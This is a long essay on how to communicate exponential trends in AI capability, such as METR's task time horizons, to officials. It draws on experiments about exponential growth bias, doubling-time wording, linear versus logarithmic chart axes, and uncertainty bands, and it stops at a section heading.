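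Seeing more data points did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students the same curves as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds for each problem. One series rose from 3 to 148 and should have gone on to about 8,100. The lines the researchers fitted to the students' answers give roughly 780 with three numbers and 320 with seven. People seem to judge growth by the steps between numbers, which are smaller when the same curve is shown with more numbers. A forecaster who lists every model's time horizon therefore can't count on readers to extend the list correctly.

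The same researchers also had a clue about the source of the error. In earlier work, people who extended a series year by year did no better than people who did it in one step, because they correctly applied the same factor every year but chose one that was too small. If this explains the error, giving readers the growth rate as a doubling time should help.

### A test of four wordings

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, by Schonger and Sele, tested this online in late March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Cases were growing by 26% a day, and measures such as social distancing would slow that to 9%.

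Half the students saw these growth rates, and the other half saw the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Within each half, some estimated case numbers after 30 days, and the rest estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. The researchers asked everyone not to use a calculator. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth. In the two rows about slowing the spread, the brackets give the share who underestimated the benefit.

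| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast spread | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
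| Days to a million cases, slow spread | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

The fast spread is ten doublings in 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 cases reflects only about four doublings, and the median of 256,000 reflects about eight. So doubling times removed much of the error, but the typical student's answer was still only a quarter of the correct number.

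The students did even better on questions about time. With doubling times, their median answer was right for all three. When they estimated days gained instead of cases avoided, the share who underestimated the benefit fell by about 50 percentage points. The difference between doubling times and growth rates on those two questions was smaller, and for the shares in brackets it could be due to chance.

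Part of the advantage of expressing growth in terms of time is arithmetic. Someone who thinks cases double eight times in 30 days instead of ten will underestimate the number of cases by a factor of four, but will expect a million cases after 37.5 days instead of 30, which is only 25% off. The numbers were also easy to work with, because going from 974 to a million takes almost exactly ten doublings, and many educated people know that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. AI thresholds are seldom such a convenient number of doublings away.

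Asking about time has an older precedent. In their 1977 experiments, Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, which people judge much better than rising ones. One group estimated the value in 1980, and the other estimated when the series would reach a given level, where the right answer was always 1980. The second group did better. In every case, at least three quarters of its answers were no later than 1982.

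*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) is a closer analysis of the 227 students who had estimated cases, not a second experiment. Most of them knew about the bias. When asked how other participants would do, 83% of the students given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times expected the others to guess too low, yet most of the students who expected this had guessed too low themselves.

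The analysis also showed that comparing two speeds of spread is harder than judging either one. The number of cases avoided should equal the fast-spread answer minus the slow-spread answer. Among students who saw the comparison first, the estimate of cases avoided was only about 37% of the difference between their own two answers when speeds were given as growth rates, and about 14% when they were given as doubling times.

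Officials face this kind of comparison whenever they consider a policy that might slow AI development. If a measure lengthened the doubling time from four months to seven, the 10-hour time horizon would reach 108 hours after two years instead of 640. A briefing could also say that the measure would delay the working-month threshold by about a year. The Swiss results favour this second version, which states the time gained. Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020) reports that during the pandemic's first year, Switzerland's federal health office often gave doubling times but rarely mentioned time gained, and the press mostly reported case numbers.

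### Warnings, steps and lessons

A forecaster can also try to correct the reader's arithmetic directly. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46% on average.

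In the second study, some participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses came closer to the real curve but did not match it. The other group was not told the doubling time, so the study can't show whether the guesses improved because of the warning about this mistake or because of the number.

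The third study has a cleaner design. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group estimated that number directly, while the other first wrote down estimates for four earlier points, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the first group's (173% higher).

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this with 124 German political science students in November 2020, after the phrase "exponential growth" had been in the news for months. They told both groups that cases had gone from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days. The group that also got the intermediate steps and a hint to keep doubling gave estimates 142% higher than the other group. They suspect that 10–15% of the American participants had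 clicked at random or not read the question, which would have pushed the averages up. The similar result in a more attentive sample makes this less of a worry.

The likely reason steps helped here but not in Wagenaar's experiments is that his students had to work out the growth factor themselves and then repeated their mistake at every step. The Americans knew the doubling time, and each step was exactly one doubling long, so they only had to multiply by two.

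General teaching about exponential growth has a poorer record. Schonger and Sele cite four studies of it. It partly reduced the bias in two, including one by Lammers and colleagues, but had almost no effect in the other two, which were about personal finance. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people may have been unusually ready to learn in March 2020 because the growth threatened their own lives and was in the news every day. An official reading several briefings in an afternoon may be less receptive, and would probably get more from four numbers that show exponential growth than from a paragraph explaining it.

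### From infections to AI

All of these experiments used students or online volunteers, and none used an AI trend. The evidence is thin even for infections. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, searched five databases for a planned review and found about a dozen studies.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth very likely carries over to AI trends, because it appears with such different topics. Mother Jones (2009) describes an experiment in which about 90% of people underestimated the size of an economy after 25 years of 5% growth. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019) describes the same tendency in savings.

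How badly readers misjudge an AI forecast probably depends on the number of doublings it covers. In the Swiss experiment, the slow spread had 3.75 doublings in 30 days, and the median answer from students who knew the doubling time was slightly too high. Two years of AI progress at seven months per doubling is 3.4 doublings, so readers might judge that forecast quite well. At 3.6 months per doubling, two years is 6.7 doublings, which is closer to the range where the students' answers were far too low.

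Two differences make AI growth harder to communicate than the growth of infections. Most people know what a million infections means, but a 640-hour time horizon needs explaining, and a reader who gets the arithmetic right can still overestimate what it means for jobs. The Swiss students could also take the growth rate as given, while officials have to judge whether it will continue. An official who expects 200 hours in two years instead of 640 may have underestimated the effect of six doublings, or may have calculated correctly and doubted that the pace would last. Only the underestimate is a bias, and better wording will not and should not remove the doubt.

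Helping people judge growth more accurately can also change their opinions. In both of the later American studies, the people who got help became more supportive of social distancing. In Germany, the effect was clear for limits on contacts but not for masks, restaurant closures or partly remote schooling. A forecaster who uses these techniques to make a fast trend vivid should therefore also apply them to the slower estimate.

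### Which models, and from when to when

A doubling time is an average over a stretch of the past, so it needs a start date, an end date and a named set of models. The effect of the dates shows up in a rough calculation from METR's figures for five models: GPT-2 (2 seconds), GPT-4 (5 minutes), o3 (110 minutes), Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours). Dividing the months between two releases by the number of doublings gives these results:

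| Starting from | Up to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Up to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 6.2 months | 5.8 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.5 months | 4.8 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 5.0 months | 3.6 months |

These are not METR's own estimates, which come from a fitted line, and they mix results from two versions of its task suite. But they show that someone could honestly report a doubling time anywhere from 3.6 to 6.2 months from one set of measurements. They also show that a single new model can greatly change an estimate that covers a short period. Adding Opus 4.6 shortened the doubling time since o3 by 1.4 months, but shortened the doubling time since GPT-2 by only 0.4 months.

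A short window shows a real change of pace sooner, but it gives a much noisier estimate. If companies release models at a steady rate, halving the window halves both the number of points and the time they span, which multiplies the uncertainty in the slope by 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

The headline comparison "from seven months to four" is also flawed because its two windows overlap. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to early 2025, so it already includes two years of the faster period. Consecutive windows with no overlap give a fairer comparison. By the same rough method, the doubling time was 6.8 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and 4.8 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, so progress still sped up, but by less than the headline suggests.

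The set of models matters because companies also release small, cheap models that were never meant to be the best. Including them all would lower the recent end of the trend line and lengthen the doubling time. "Leading models at the time of their release" is a reasonable set if the writer uses it consistently. The description should also name the version of the test, since METR's estimated doubling time fell when it changed its task suite.

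Ideally the forecaster chooses the time period before seeing what growth rate it gives, and reports the long-run rate next to the recent one. If the two rates would lead to different decisions, an official needs to know that more than either rate.

### A form of words

For the 10-hour example, a briefing note could put it like this:

In METR's tests, the length of software tasks that leading AI models complete with about a 50% success rate doubled roughly every four months between 2023 and January 2026. If that pace continued, the length would grow from 10 hours today to 20 hours after four months, 40 after eight, 80 after twelve, and 160, about a working month, after sixteen. At the slower average pace since 2019, reaching 160 hours would take about 28 months.

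The published version should replace "after sixteen" with a month and year, because people forward briefing notes and "today" goes out of date. A table can give the yearly multiple for readers who want to compare trends. Yearly multiples of 3.3 and 8 show the difference more plainly than doubling times of seven and four months, but none of these experiments tested that format. A reader might well double an eightfold yearly increase to get sixteenfold growth over two years instead of 64-fold.

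The evidence for giving a doubling time instead of a percentage comes mainly from the one Swiss experiment, where the effect on the median was large. Two experiments in different countries, with similar results, support giving the intermediate steps. The Swiss experiment also supports giving the time to a threshold, and Timmers and Wagenaar's falling series provides some further support. An error in the starting point matters less to the threshold date than an error in the doubling time. A time horizon that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time, or four months here, while choosing the wrong doubling time moves it by a year. This is why the note's last sentence gives a second date. Only arithmetic supports including it, and no experiment has shown whether readers take in a second date or just remember the nearer one.

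## Choosing a linear or a logarithmic axis

Many officials will first see the growth rate as a line on a chart, and the shape of that line depends on the vertical axis. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but a curve that keeps getting steeper on a linear one, where equal distances stand for equal amounts.

### Five values on two axes

Suppose five leading models come out eight months apart and the 50% time horizon doubles every four months, so each model's horizon is four times as long as the previous one's. A designer draws the five values on two charts, each 16 centimetres tall.

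| Model | Time horizon | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 0.6 mm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 1 hour | 2.5 mm | 4 cm |
| 3 | 4 hours | 1 cm | 8 cm |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| 5 | 64 hours | 16 cm | 16 cm |

The growth rate never changed, but a reader of the linear chart would conclude that very little happened for 16 months and that the newest model then broke away from the rest. Steady doubling always looks like this when the newest value sets the top of the axis. Eight months earlier, with 16 hours at the top, model 4 would have seemed to break away in the same way.

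A reader of the logarithmic chart would correctly see a steady rate of growth. But the step from model 1 to model 2, which added 45 minutes, looks the same size as the step from model 4 to model 5, which added 48 hours. The chart also makes the uncertainty look smaller. An interval of 32 to 128 hours around the newest model is only 4 centimetres long, whereas on the linear chart it would be 24 centimetres long and run off the page.

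Now suppose a sixth model arrives eight months later with a time horizon of 128 hours. The horizon has doubled instead of quadrupling, so the pace has halved. On the linear chart, this 64-hour jump is the biggest yet. On the logarithmic chart, the line bends because the point rises 2 centimetres instead of 4. An official who wants to know whether progress is slowing could easily get the wrong answer from the linear chart.

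### The American experiments

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of the two axes. It randomly assigned 2,074 US residents, recruited online in April 2020, to see the US COVID-19 death toll on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. It asked about worry and policy before testing understanding, so that people would not study the chart more closely than they would in a newspaper.

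One question was whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, which nobody could answer from the news, the scores were about 92% and 10%. Guessing would have produced a better score than 10%, so most of the logarithmic group probably mistook the flatter stretch of the line for the smaller increase.

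The participants also predicted the death toll a week ahead. The average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, Romano and colleagues report in a blog post on the experiment. The actual figure was 54,256. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group made predictions within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast. The two groups were about equally confident.

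The labels may explain some of this. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the logarithmic chart had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. The latest toll, about 39,000, was 59% of the way up that gap. Anyone who read the gap as a linear scale would have taken the toll to be about 63,000, which was too high even for the following week.

The results on attitudes were mixed. The linear group was somewhat more worried about the health crisis, but not about the economic one. It wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed for longer, but was less in favour of closing them in the first place. It was more willing to support a tax to pay for masks, but less likely to wear them. Romano and colleagues, who had not expected some of these results, suggest that the linear chart made people expect a longer pandemic, so they doubted that closures could last long enough and thought masks would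 need rationing.

A bigger problem with the policy findings is that none of these four differences is close to statistically significant when the two groups are compared directly. They appear only after the researchers adjust for other answers, including whether people had understood the chart and what they had predicted. The chart had changed those answers, so adjusting for them loses much of the benefit of random assignment. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the axis affects what people want governments to do, though it is strong evidence that the axis affects understanding.

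*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) found more consistent effects on attitudes. In one of its studies, 265 Americans rated outbreaks on seven-point scales. Those who saw linear charts rated growth 5.3 on average, against 4.5 for those who saw logarithmic ones. The gap was much smaller for danger (5.85 against 5.67) and for the need for strong policies (5.42 against 5.16). A larger study, with 891 people, found effects in the same direction, and the logarithmic charts also reduced people's intentions to wear masks and keep their distance.

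The abstract of an earlier version, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, adds that logarithmic charts made predictions less accurate, but this result depends on the analysis. In the first two studies, Ryan and Evers found no significant difference using the tests they had registered in advance. They did find one when they trimmed extreme answers more heavily and analysed each person's predictions together, which they consider the better method. About three quarters of the predictions in those studies were too low on either axis.

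According to the same abstract, education "reduces, but does not eliminate" the effects. One group watched a 1-minute-45-second clip from a video by the news site Vox, while a comparison group watched a painter explain how to paint a landscape. Among the 739 people who passed the attention checks, the clip cut the effect of the axis on growth ratings by roughly a third to a half. In another study, Ryan and Evers explained both kinds of chart at the end, and only 43% of participants could then identify the main feature of a logarithmic one. An official may therefore misread a slide even after hearing a good explanation.

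### Why other studies disagree

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found that the choice of axis had no effect on attitudes. In early April 2020, 2,500 Canadians saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. All three groups gave nearly the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected to return to work.

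But 54% of the participants gave the stay-at-home instruction the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a more dramatic chart to raise support. Sevi and colleagues also suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen plenty of both charts in the news. Neither is likely to be true of an official new to AI, so the choice of axis may still matter despite the Canadian result.

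An Austrian experiment supports using a logarithmic axis. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With linear charts, their estimates were too low. With logarithmic charts, their estimates were close to correct for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and more accurate than with linear charts for the one that grew by 34%. For faster outbreaks, estimates were clearly worst with a linear chart whose axis ran up to 10,000, far above the data. A forecaster makes a similar chart by extending a linear axis to include a threshold that is still years away.

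Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to all their volunteers beforehand and had them look ten days ahead instead of seven. Those differences may partly explain why their results conflict with the American ones. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), a Lithuanian experiment, offers a more general explanation, that each axis suits a different task. It gave 95 students invented case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The table shows the share who answered correctly.

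| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off Spain's cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country the Czech Republic would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the second task, 52% of the students with the logarithmic chart thought the two increases were equal, because the distances on the page were equal. When the students predicted a number for the Czech Republic, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. Before any teaching, languages students and computer science students did about equally badly.

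The researchers designed the questions to expose the weaknesses of each axis, so the percentages do not measure how often people misread ordinary charts. But the pattern fits other work. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*. According to the Lithuanian team, they found that a logarithmic axis can reduce the underestimation of growth but can also lead people to overestimate it.

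Even scientists can misread logarithmic axes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) found these axes in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015, yet the ecologists surveyed read linear charts more accurately than logarithmic ones. A common mistake was to assume that a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes meant a linear relationship.

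*Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas, 2025) tested how well people notice differences in shape. Participants saw 20 small charts at a time and picked the one that looked most different. Nineteen came from the same growth curve and one from a curve that bent more or less sharply. Each axis had a slight advantage for some combinations of curves. *Graphical Perception in a Pandemic*, a talk on this and two related experiments, explains that this is because a curve among straight lines is easier to spot than a straight line among curves. On a logarithmic chart of AI progress, steady doubling appears as a straight line and a change of pace as a curve, so this result favours the logarithmic axis for showing whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

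The experiments also complicate the common advice to use a linear axis to alarm people and a logarithmic one to calm them. The Lithuanian researchers suggest that someone could do the reverse, using a logarithmic chart to stress growth and a linear one to play it down. Romano's logarithmic group predicted more deaths than the linear group but was, if anything, less worried, so a forecaster can't assume that a reader who predicts a higher number also feels more urgency.

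### Equal distances, unequal difficulty

A reader who understands logarithmic axes perfectly can still draw a wrong conclusion from METR's chart, because the axis shows human time and most people care about how capable the AI is. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks to compare the two. Their statistical method gives each task a difficulty, θ, based mainly on how often the models solve it, and each model an ability, α. A model's chance of success, p, then follows from

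log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

where β is the same for every model. If the logarithmic axis were evenly spaced in difficulty, a plot of θ against human time on that axis would be a straight line. It is close to one, except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

An example with invented numbers shows why the flat stretch matters. Suppose β = 1 and difficulty rises by 0.2 between a 3-minute and a 30-minute task, then by 2 between a 30-minute and a 5-hour task. A model with a 3-minute time horizon needs 0.2 more ability to reach a 30-minute horizon, which raises its success rate on 3-minute tasks from 50% to 55%. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours covers the same distance on a logarithmic chart but requires 2 more ability, which raises the model's success rate on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88%.

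The flat stretch matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for it, the estimated time horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's ability directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. The long-run trend therefore holds up well, but an official should not treat a jump from 4 to 15 minutes as equal to a jump from 4 to 15 hours.

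The study assumes that METR's tasks are representative and the human times are sound, and it covers software tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly beyond that. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, models could cross it quickly without improving much, while a steep stretch would slow them down even if they improved a lot. Difficulty may also rise differently in other kinds of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats its time horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as universal constants.

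### Cost on a logarithmic axis

AI companies and testers often plot test scores on a linear vertical axis against cost or computing power on a logarithmic horizontal axis. If the result is a rising straight line, each equal gain in the score multiplies the cost by the same amount, even though the chart shows steady improvement. Suppose a model's score rises 10 points whenever its users spend ten times as much. If it scores 50% at $1 per task, it will score 80% at $1,000, and $900 of that pays for the last 10 points.

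ARC Prize, which runs a visual puzzle test called ARC-AGI, published a well-known chart of this kind in December 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 per puzzle and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The score rose by about 12 percentage points over 7.4 doublings of computing power, or 1.6 points per doubling. On a linear axis with the first result 1 millimetre from the left edge, the second would be about 17 centimetres from the edge and only slightly higher.

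The philosopher Toby Ord criticised charts with a logarithmic cost axis because a line that looks like healthy progress can represent exponentially growing costs. ARC Prize itself pointed out that people could solve the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle. But a linear axis could not show the cheap models clearly next to the expensive ones, and a score that is very expensive to achieve today may soon cost much less.

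Adding "Each step to the right costs ten times as much" to the label solves most of the problem. METR's chart does not show cost at all, so a briefing that uses it to argue that AI will replace paid work should give the cost separately.

### Which chart to use

A linear axis works well over a short period. After three doublings, which take one year if the doubling time is four months, the oldest value is still an eighth as high as the newest, or 2 centimetres on a 16-centimetre chart. After six doublings it is only 2.5 millimetres high, and readers can no longer see what the early growth was like. A linear axis is also better for questions about amounts, such as how many hours longer the newest model's time horizon is than the previous model's.

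For a trend that covers several years, the question is usually how fast it is growing and whether the pace has changed, and a logarithmic axis shows both. Its main weakness is that people misread the values, but labels can help. Calling Bullshit's *logarithmic scales* recommends labeling the axis in the original units rather than in logarithms. For time horizons, the labels would be "15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours", with a gridline at each doubling.

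The Lithuanian experiment gives some support for extra labels. After the first round, the students saw two slides explaining their chart, then the same chart with more labels and gridlines. With the logarithmic axis, the share of students who read Spain's cases correctly rose from 35% to 89% in computer science, but only from 50% to 58% in languages. Every student got the explanation along with the labels and answered the same questions a second time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels.

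Ryan and Evers recommend showing both charts side by side with an explanation, but neither they nor Romano and colleagues tested this. Romano and colleagues considered adding a group that saw both charts, but chose larger groups instead. They expected people to rely on the linear chart and ignore the other. If they are right, showing both would bring back the sudden break at the newest model. Someone may also copy one chart into a post without the other, so each needs its own full set of labels.

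*Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) proposed another option, a hybrid scale made of linear sections joined together. *Beyond Log Scales* (2025) tested it in bar charts. People preferred it to a logarithmic scale, felt more confident and did about as well on the tasks. It could suit a bar chart of a few models, but on a trend chart it would turn steady doubling into a series of small curves, so readers would lose the straight line that makes a change of pace easy to see.

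For a briefing on a trend forecast, the best choice on this evidence is one logarithmic chart with labelled doublings, and a short table of the same values in hours underneath. None of these experiments used AI data or tested officials, so the forecaster should try the chart on a few colleagues first. With the five values from the example, the caption could read:

> Each gridline marks twice the value of the one below it, so a straight line means that task length keeps doubling at the same pace. The first step, from model 1 to model 2, added 45 minutes, and the last added 48 hours.

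The two figures at the end should stay if there is room for only part of this, because half the Lithuanian students shown a logarithmic chart read equal distances on it as equal amounts.

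## Showing uncertainty on the chart

The values on a well-labeled chart may still be wrong. METR could have picked other tasks, the human times it recorded may be too long or too short, and fitting a different curve to the same passes and failures would have given a different time horizon. METR's error bars cover the choice of tasks but not the human times or the choice of curve. The trend line's slope is also uncertain because only a few dozen models determine it. The slope has a separate interval, which readers can't work out from the error bars.

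### What METR's error bars leave out

In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR estimated how much each of these could change the leading models' 50% time horizons.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect | In the error bars? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting them might lower the horizons by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is plausible | No |
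| Choice of curve | Other reasonable curves give results up to 35% lower | No |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, because a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on the few long tasks. As a check, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose text is public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a few AI research problems that Opus 4.6 almost always solved and Opus 4.5 solved half the time at best. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

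According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, and METR finds that four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are often ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the top scores in a multiple-choice exam include some lucky guesses. If a 5-hour task is listed as 15 hours, a model that solves it gets credit for a 15-hour task.

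To estimate how errors in its task lengths affect the time horizons, METR added random errors of increasing size to the task lengths and recalculated the horizons. For Opus 4.6, adding as much error as the data already contain raises the time horizon by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Removing the existing errors should then lower it by the same factor, from 12 hours to about 7 hours 38 minutes. But the effect in individual runs ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so METR warns against relying on the exact figure.

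The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a few seconds, so a few failures on such tasks make the fitted curve shallower. This raises a strong model's 50% time horizon and lowers its 80% one. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

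One remedy is to fit the same steepness for every model. METR found that this predicts results on unseen tasks better than its usual method, as did Nguyen and Fithian. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over eight hours. METR's interval is so wide that this estimate falls well inside it, as do those from most other reasonable modeling choices.

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler put the effect of a systematic timing error at a factor of 2.3 and found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. METR ignores attempts in which the person failed, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and counting such attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%.

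None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, but an error that affects only the long tasks could move it further. Suppose the leading time horizon appears to grow from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the tasks listed as eight hours really take four, there were only two doublings, of six months each. This could happen if experts overestimated how long the untimed long tasks take. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that systematic errors in those estimates could have distorted, in either direction, how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. Timed tasks could instead look shorter than they are if METR's more skilled participants did the harder ones, and the true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

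### One model, 14 months

In METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits, Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He adds that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The top of the interval is 11.2 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.5 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 14 months of progress. Based on this measurement alone, Opus 4.5 could be more than eight months ahead of its central estimate or nearly six months behind it.

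An official might conclude that a forecast starting from such a number is worthless. The table shows how long it would take to reach 167 hours (one working month) from different starting values.

| Time horizon today | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min (bottom of the interval) | 6.5 | 26 months | 46 months |
| 2 h 25 min (half the central estimate) | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
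| 4 h 49 min (central estimate) | 5.1 | 20 months | 36 months |
| 20 h 25 min (top of the interval) | 3.0 | 12 months | 21 months |

Halving the starting value adds only one doubling to the wait for a threshold, or four months if the doubling time is four months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven makes the whole wait 75% longer. If the threshold is n doublings away, the slower pace adds 3n months, which is more than four months whenever n is greater than 1.33.

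The top and bottom rows also overstate the problem slightly, because a forecaster would normally start from the fitted line, which averages over many models, rather than from one model's result. So the chart needs to show a range of dates for the threshold, as well as a bar on each point showing the wide range for that model.

### How people read error bars

*Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) tested people who publish such charts. On a website, 473 researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience or medicine saw two averages with error bars. They moved one of the averages until they thought the difference was just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some saw 95% confidence intervals, and others saw standard error bars, which are about half as long.

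Many of the researchers did not properly distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars, and a common mistake was to move the bars until their ends just touched. For two independent averages with equally long 95% intervals, that is too far apart to show a difference that is just significant at the 5% level. Each bar extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its average, so the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of a difference is √2 times that of one average, so the gap is 3.92/√2, or about 2.8, standard errors of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 6 times in 1,000. At the 5% level, the bars would still overlap by more than a quarter of their length. Standard error bars that just touch are too close together, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16 times in 100.

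The researchers also overlooked whether the two averages came from the same people or from different ones. A similar problem affects METR's chart because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the tasks are too easy, every model's time horizon will be overestimated, but their order might not change. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so readers can't tell from two overlapping bars how uncertain the difference between the models is. Kwa says that it is a bit less uncertain than the bars suggest, but still too uncertain for anyone to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. A briefing that compares two models should give an interval for the ratio of their time horizons, so that readers don't have to compare bars.

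*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) found that some students who saw a range for tomorrow's high temperature thought it showed the day's low and high. An official could well make the same mistake and read "1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes" as the shortest and longest tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 can do. A label such as "METR's estimate could be this far off" would make that mistake less likely.

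### Shaded bands

A shaded band usually surrounds a trend line, not a single point. In *The Perception of Visual Uncertainty Representation by Non-Experts*, Tak, Toet and van Erp (2014) studied how people read bands when they know nothing about the subject. The researchers showed 140 people the uncertain boundary between two layers of earth, drawn in seven styles, and asked how likely the boundary was to pass through various points.

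With every style, most people's answers roughly followed a bell curve, with the highest probability in the middle of the band and less toward the edges. But the answers changed with the style of drawing and with whether the chart had a central line. A designer who picks a soft edge because it looks better may also change how certain the forecast seems.

The more serious difficulty is deciding what the band should cover. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Extrapolating two years at these rates from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.8 hours gives a central forecast of about 230 hours, with a band from 112 to 545 hours. That band spans 2.3 doublings, while the uncertainty about Opus 4.5 today spans 3.5. The forecast looks more certain than the present measurement because the band includes only the uncertainty in the slope.

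The band also assumes that the pace since 2023 continues. If growth went back to one doubling every seven months, the time horizon after two years would be about 52 hours, less than half the bottom of the band. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable shapes for the trend fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts. A band around a single straight line can't show those differences. A forecaster who still wants to use one should label it "Range if the pace since 2023 continues".

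### The hurricane cone

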